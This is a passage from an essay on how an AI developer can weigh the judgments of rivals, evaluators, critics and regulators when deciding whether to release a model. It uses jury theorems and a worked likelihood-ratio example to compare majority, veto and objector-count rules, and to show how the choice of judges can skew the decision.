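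This comparison works only if the judges in both groups are equally accurate. A thousand independent judges who were right 70% of the time would split about 700 to 300, so an almost even split suggests they are much less accurate. If they are right 51% of the time, a margin of 14 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.75. The 12 to 0 vote, from judges who are right 70% of the time, has a ratio of about 26,000.

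List also shows that the margin isn't enough when judges make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The builders in the earlier example approved 85% of good steps and 65% of bad ones. One more approval and one more objection from them would leave the margin unchanged but cut the odds that the step is good by almost half.

The developer's starting confidence also affects how large a majority it should require. In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) calculate the best special majority from the group's size, its members' ability and any initial leaning towards the status quo. If wrongly going ahead is four times as bad as wrongly deferring, a developer's starting confidence of 80% that the step is good exactly offsets that difference, and a simple majority is best again.

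### Counting only the objectors

Rohin Shah, who called defining the reference class the hardest part of the problem, also warns against a rule that lets a developer go ahead with a step only if fewer than a fixed number of people think it is harmful. If that number is well below half of the group, the developer will give up good steps, and if it is well above half, the developer will take bad ones.

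Suppose twenty-five judges are each right 70% of the time, and three objections are enough to stop a step. A good step attracts 7.5 mistaken objections on average and is stopped 99% of the time. If the developer requires twenty objections instead, a bad step goes ahead 81% of the time. Requiring a majority of thirteen stops about 2% of good steps and allows about 2% of bad ones.

The error comes from ignoring the supporters. If a step starts at even odds of being good or bad, three objections alone make it about 13 times as likely to be bad as good. But if the other twenty-two judges approve, approvals outnumber objections by nineteen, and the step is about ten million times as likely to be good as bad.

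A developer can easily make this mistake without adopting any formal rule, because people who see no problem with a release have little reason to write in. It should ask everyone on a fixed list and record approvals, objections and missing answers separately. If it can't do that, it should at least estimate how many people examined the release.

### Giving everyone a veto

Giving every member a veto reverses the curse, because any one of them can then block a good step. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed dead.

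Real vetoes can also rest on an honest judgment about the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements, on the grounds that it would hinder peace talks. That one member's estimate, right or wrong, outweighed all the others'.

A developer that defers whenever anyone in its reference class objects creates the original curse with the sign reversed. The mathematics is the same, so if V* = +1, at least one of five members wrongly objects 58% of the time. Adding members makes this worse. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a good step goes ahead 17% of the time with five judges but only 3% with ten. A developer that widens the group for the reasons given earlier therefore also has to drop the single-objection rule.

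Pivotal reasoning may also stop veto holders from using their vetoes honestly, because a veto matters only if everyone else approves. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that when jurors reason this way, a unanimity rule can lead juries to convict many innocent people and acquit many guilty ones, and that a larger jury may convict the innocent more often.

Similarly, each of the five judges would use its veto on 42% of its unfavourable impressions, by the same calculation as for labs that act on only some of their favourable impressions. The group would then miss 49% of good steps and take 18% of bad ones, compared with 16% of each under a majority vote. A group of twelve judges would take 21% of bad steps.

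People seem to do some of this in practice. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six and found that, under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory matched individual votes better than it matched the groups' decisions, so the 18% and 21% are better read as a warning than as predictions of how real groups will decide.

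Rules other than unanimity can create the same problem. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) shows that people with the same aims have reason to vote honestly under a qualified majority rule only if it is the best such rule. A developer that sets its approval threshold much too high, hoping to be safe, gives its advisers a reason to approve steps they doubt.

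Requiring unanimity also slows large groups down. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a committee that considers proposals one at a time until enough members approve one. It finds that unanimity causes excessive delay, while requiring too few votes lets poor proposals through.

Even when everyone approves, the developer should ask how that happened. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if someone may have captured the judges, a unanimous verdict can be less trustworthy than one with some dissent. If twelve judges are each right 70% of the time, twelve approvals have a likelihood ratio of about 26,000. A 1% chance that someone has pressured all twelve into approving reduces that ratio to 2.4. A vote of eleven to one still has a ratio of about 4,800, because the dissent shows that the judges were not all pressured into approving.

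A veto makes more sense as a form of authority, for example when a government is entitled to forbid a release.

### One decision worked in full

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model, and the judges are independent. The numbers in this example are invented, and positive numbers favour the release. The release is as likely to be good as bad before anyone judges it, so the sum starts at zero.

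The developer thinks the release is good, and it is right about such questions 75% of the time. This contributes ln(0.75/0.25), or +1.10.

Three able rivals have held back from releasing something similar. If their restraint reflects only their judgment, and each is right 70% of the time, each contributes −ln(0.7/0.3), or −0.85. The total is 1.10 − 2.54 = −1.44.

If each rival would hold back half the time for business reasons anyway, its restraint has the likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.65 worked out earlier and contributes only −0.27. The total is then 1.10 − 0.80, which comes to +0.29 using unrounded values. The remaining calculations use this discounted figure.

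An organisation that could have built such a model decided not to because of the risk, and still opposes the release. It is right 65% of the time, so its judgment contributes −ln(0.65/0.35), or −0.62, and the total falls to −0.33. An outside evaluator who is right 75% of the time then tests the model and approves the release, adding 1.10 and raising the total to +0.77.

Finally, a second evaluator approves after rereading the first evaluator's test results. If the developer wrongly counts this approval as another independent judgment, it adds a further 1.10 and gets +1.87.

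The probability that the release is good is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The last two columns show what the developer would decide with two different bars.

| Judgments counted | Total | Chance that the release is good | Equal stakes (bar 0) | Wrong "go" costs four times as much (bar 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | +1.10 | 75% | Go | Hold |
| Developer and three rivals at face value | −1.44 | 19% | Hold | Hold |
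| Developer and three rivals, discounted | +0.29 | 57% | Go | Hold |
| The same, plus the opted-out organisation | −0.33 | 42% | Hold | Hold |
| The same, plus one evaluator | +0.77 | 68% | Go | Hold |
| The same, plus the repeated evaluation | +1.87 | 87% | Go | Go |

If both mistakes are equally serious, the developer should go ahead whenever the release is more likely good than bad, so the bar is 0. The decision then changes almost every time the developer adds someone. If wrongly going ahead is four times as serious as wrongly holding back, the release has to be more than four times as likely to be good as bad, so the bar is ln 4, or 1.39. The developer should then hold back with every group in the table except the one that counts the same tests twice.

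The best total is +0.77, because it includes all the evidence and counts it once. A second evaluator who only rereads the first one's results might catch an error in the analysis, but can't catch a flaw in the tests. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes an extreme case, in which 90% of a population belong to the same religion and take their opinion on some topic from one guru, so a head count would treat one person's opinion as a large majority. The essay also notes that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives extra weight to agreement among forecasters who usually differ.

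A simple majority would handle this case badly because it gives a rival that may have been short of money the same weight as an evaluator who spent weeks testing the model. With one evaluator, the count is two in favour and four against, so the developer would hold even if the stakes were equal.

Some steps should have a lower bar. Suppose the step is to release a repair for a security flaw that attackers are already using, and wrongly holding it back does four times as much harm as wrongly releasing it. The bar is then −1.39, and the developer should release the repair for every group in the table except the one where it takes the rivals' restraint at face value.

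### Checks against choosing a convenient group

A developer that picks its group after seeing the results can recreate the unilateralist's curse inside a single company, because the most optimistic group then decides, as the most optimistic actor does in the original model. Suppose the developer has three independent panels of five judges, each judge right 70% of the time. A majority of any one panel favours a bad step 16% of the time. A developer free to use any of the three panels has a 41% chance of finding at least one that favours the bad step, and with five panels the chance is 59%.

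The simplest way for a developer to avoid choosing judges for their answers is to fix the group, the weights and the threshold before learning anyone's verdict. Usually the developer already knows some of the verdicts, because rivals have acted publicly and critics have published their views. In that case, it can ask someone who hasn't seen them to choose the group from descriptions of each judge's expertise, access and interests. It can also keep a dated list of the judges. If the list has changed since the verdicts came in, and each change moved the total in the same direction, the developer has probably been choosing judges for their answers.

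Any reason for excluding someone has to apply to both sides. Suppose the developer in the worked example excludes its rivals because they have a financial interest in the release. The developer has one too, so the same rule excludes its own view. That leaves the opted-out organisation and the evaluator, with a total of +0.48. If the developer excluded only the rivals, the total would be +1.58, which is above the stricter bar. A developer can test a rule by naming a supporter of the release whom the rule would exclude. If it can't name one, it may be excluding the critics because it objects to their conclusion, though sometimes the people who lack access to a model are all on one side.

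The developer should also write down why it gave each judge a particular weight. Someone else can check a reason like "right about four of six earlier models", while "too pessimistic" only restates the developer's verdict on the judge. Writing the reasons down also makes double counting easier to spot, because a reader can see when two entries cite the same test results.

Next, the developer should rerun the sum with other defensible groups, leaving out one judge or kind of judge at a time. In the worked example, leaving out the opted-out organisation raises the total from 0.77 to 1.392, just above the stricter bar of 1.386. A company that wanted to release the model could therefore get the result it wanted by finding a reason to drop that one organisation. If it reports a confident decision without mentioning how much depends on that choice, readers should suspect that it skipped the check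 or left out an unwelcome result.

Finally, the developer should keep authority out of the sum. Suppose a regulator with the right to forbid the release refuses permission, and the developer treats it as a judge who is right 60% of the time. The refusal subtracts 0.41 and leaves +0.37, so with equal stakes the developer would go ahead despite the refusal. A sign of this mistake is that other people's approvals have outweighed an official decision. The developer can make the same mistake in reverse by adding a regulator's permission to the sum when the regulator never examined the model. The developer should first ask whether anyone entitled to stop the step has done so. If nobody has, it can use the sum to decide whether it wants to go ahead.

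### Are the numbers too precise?

The digits in a total such as +0.77 are largely false precision, because nobody knows whether an evaluator is right 75% of the time. The difference between 1.392 and 1.386 means nothing, and a developer would be foolish to release a dangerous model because of it.

The percentages also may not hold for a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a person's accuracy depends on the type of question. Judges who are usually right may be mostly wrong when the evidence is misleading. An evaluator's 75% is an average over easy and hard cases, and a new kind of model may well be a hard case.

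A developer that doesn't put numbers on these guesses still makes them. One that gives everyone an equal vote assumes that everyone is equally accurate, and one that defers to any objection assumes that no amount of support can outweigh a single critic. Writing the assumptions as numbers lets other people see them and try different ones.

A developer can do this by varying each number over a range it finds plausible. The table starts from the total of +0.77 and changes one assumption at a time.

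| Assumption | Range | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's accuracy | 65% to 80% | +0.29 to +1.06 |
| How often each rival holds back for business reasons | 25% to 75% | +0.11 to +1.23 |
| Opted-out organisation's accuracy | 70% to 60% | +0.55 to +0.99 |
| Evaluator's accuracy | 70% to 80% | +0.52 to +1.06 |

Every total is above 0 and below 1.39, so no single change within these ranges alters the decision, whether the stakes are equal or a wrong "go" is four times as bad. Treating the three rivals as one judge, in case they all relied on the same source, gives +1.31 and leaves the decision unchanged. But if all four assumptions are wrong in the same direction, the total could be as low as −0.85 or as high as +2.02, and the decision could change.

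The developer can also calculate how accurate a judge would have to be to change the result. Before the evaluator reports, the total is −0.33. With equal stakes, an approval reverses the decision if the evaluator is right more than 58% of the time. The developer therefore only needs to know whether the evaluator's accuracy is clearly above 58%, not whether it is 70% or 80%.

### When the decision changes with the group

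If reasonable groups lead to different decisions, the developer should first find out which judgment causes the difference and whether more evidence could settle it. Another opinion is useful only if it might change the developer's decision. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) makes this point about projects that one reviewer has already approved. A second review is pointless if the organisation would accept the project even if the second reviewer rejected it.

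When the total is +0.77 and the stakes are equal, the developer gains nothing by asking another judge who is right 60% of the time, because an objection would lower the total only to +0.37 and leave the decision unchanged. A judge who is right 75% of the time is worth asking, because an objection would lower the total to −0.33 and reverse the decision.

Even a good evaluator's approval may not be enough to clear the stricter bar. Starting from −0.33, the developer needs approval from someone who is right about 85% of the time to get past 1.39. In an earlier example, an evaluator was that accurate after reading a model's training records, but only 60% accurate after testing the finished model. The developer would do better to open its records to an evaluator than to hire several who can see only the finished model, especially if they would all run similar tests.

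Waiting for this evidence makes sense when delay does little harm. At −0.33, the release has a 42% chance of being good. If the evaluator is right 75% of the time, the chance that the release is good and gets approved is 0.42 × 0.75, or 31.5%, and the chance that it is bad and gets approved is 0.58 × 0.25, or 14.5%. If a bad release does as much harm as a good one does good, hearing from this evaluator is worth the difference, about 17% of the value of a good release. A month's wait that loses 5% of that value is therefore worthwhile, but one that loses 30% isn't. Delay can also be harmful in itself, as with the security repair, so the developer has to estimate the harm from waiting.

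More testing won't settle every disagreement. Two groups may agree on what a model can do but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or about whether people abroad should have a say. If the step is serious, the developer should let a wider group decide, for example through a vote of the labs that could take the same step or an independent panel that includes people who would bear the risk.

The developer should choose the body and agree to accept its answer before learning which way it leans. Otherwise the body is one more group that the developer can use or ignore. Bostrom and colleagues suggest combining several norms, so that actors follow existing institutions where these work, hold a vote where they can, and imagine how a vote would go where they can't. An imagined vote is the weakest option for a developer whose decision keeps changing depending on which group it counts, because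 the developer would have to both choose the voters and guess their answers.
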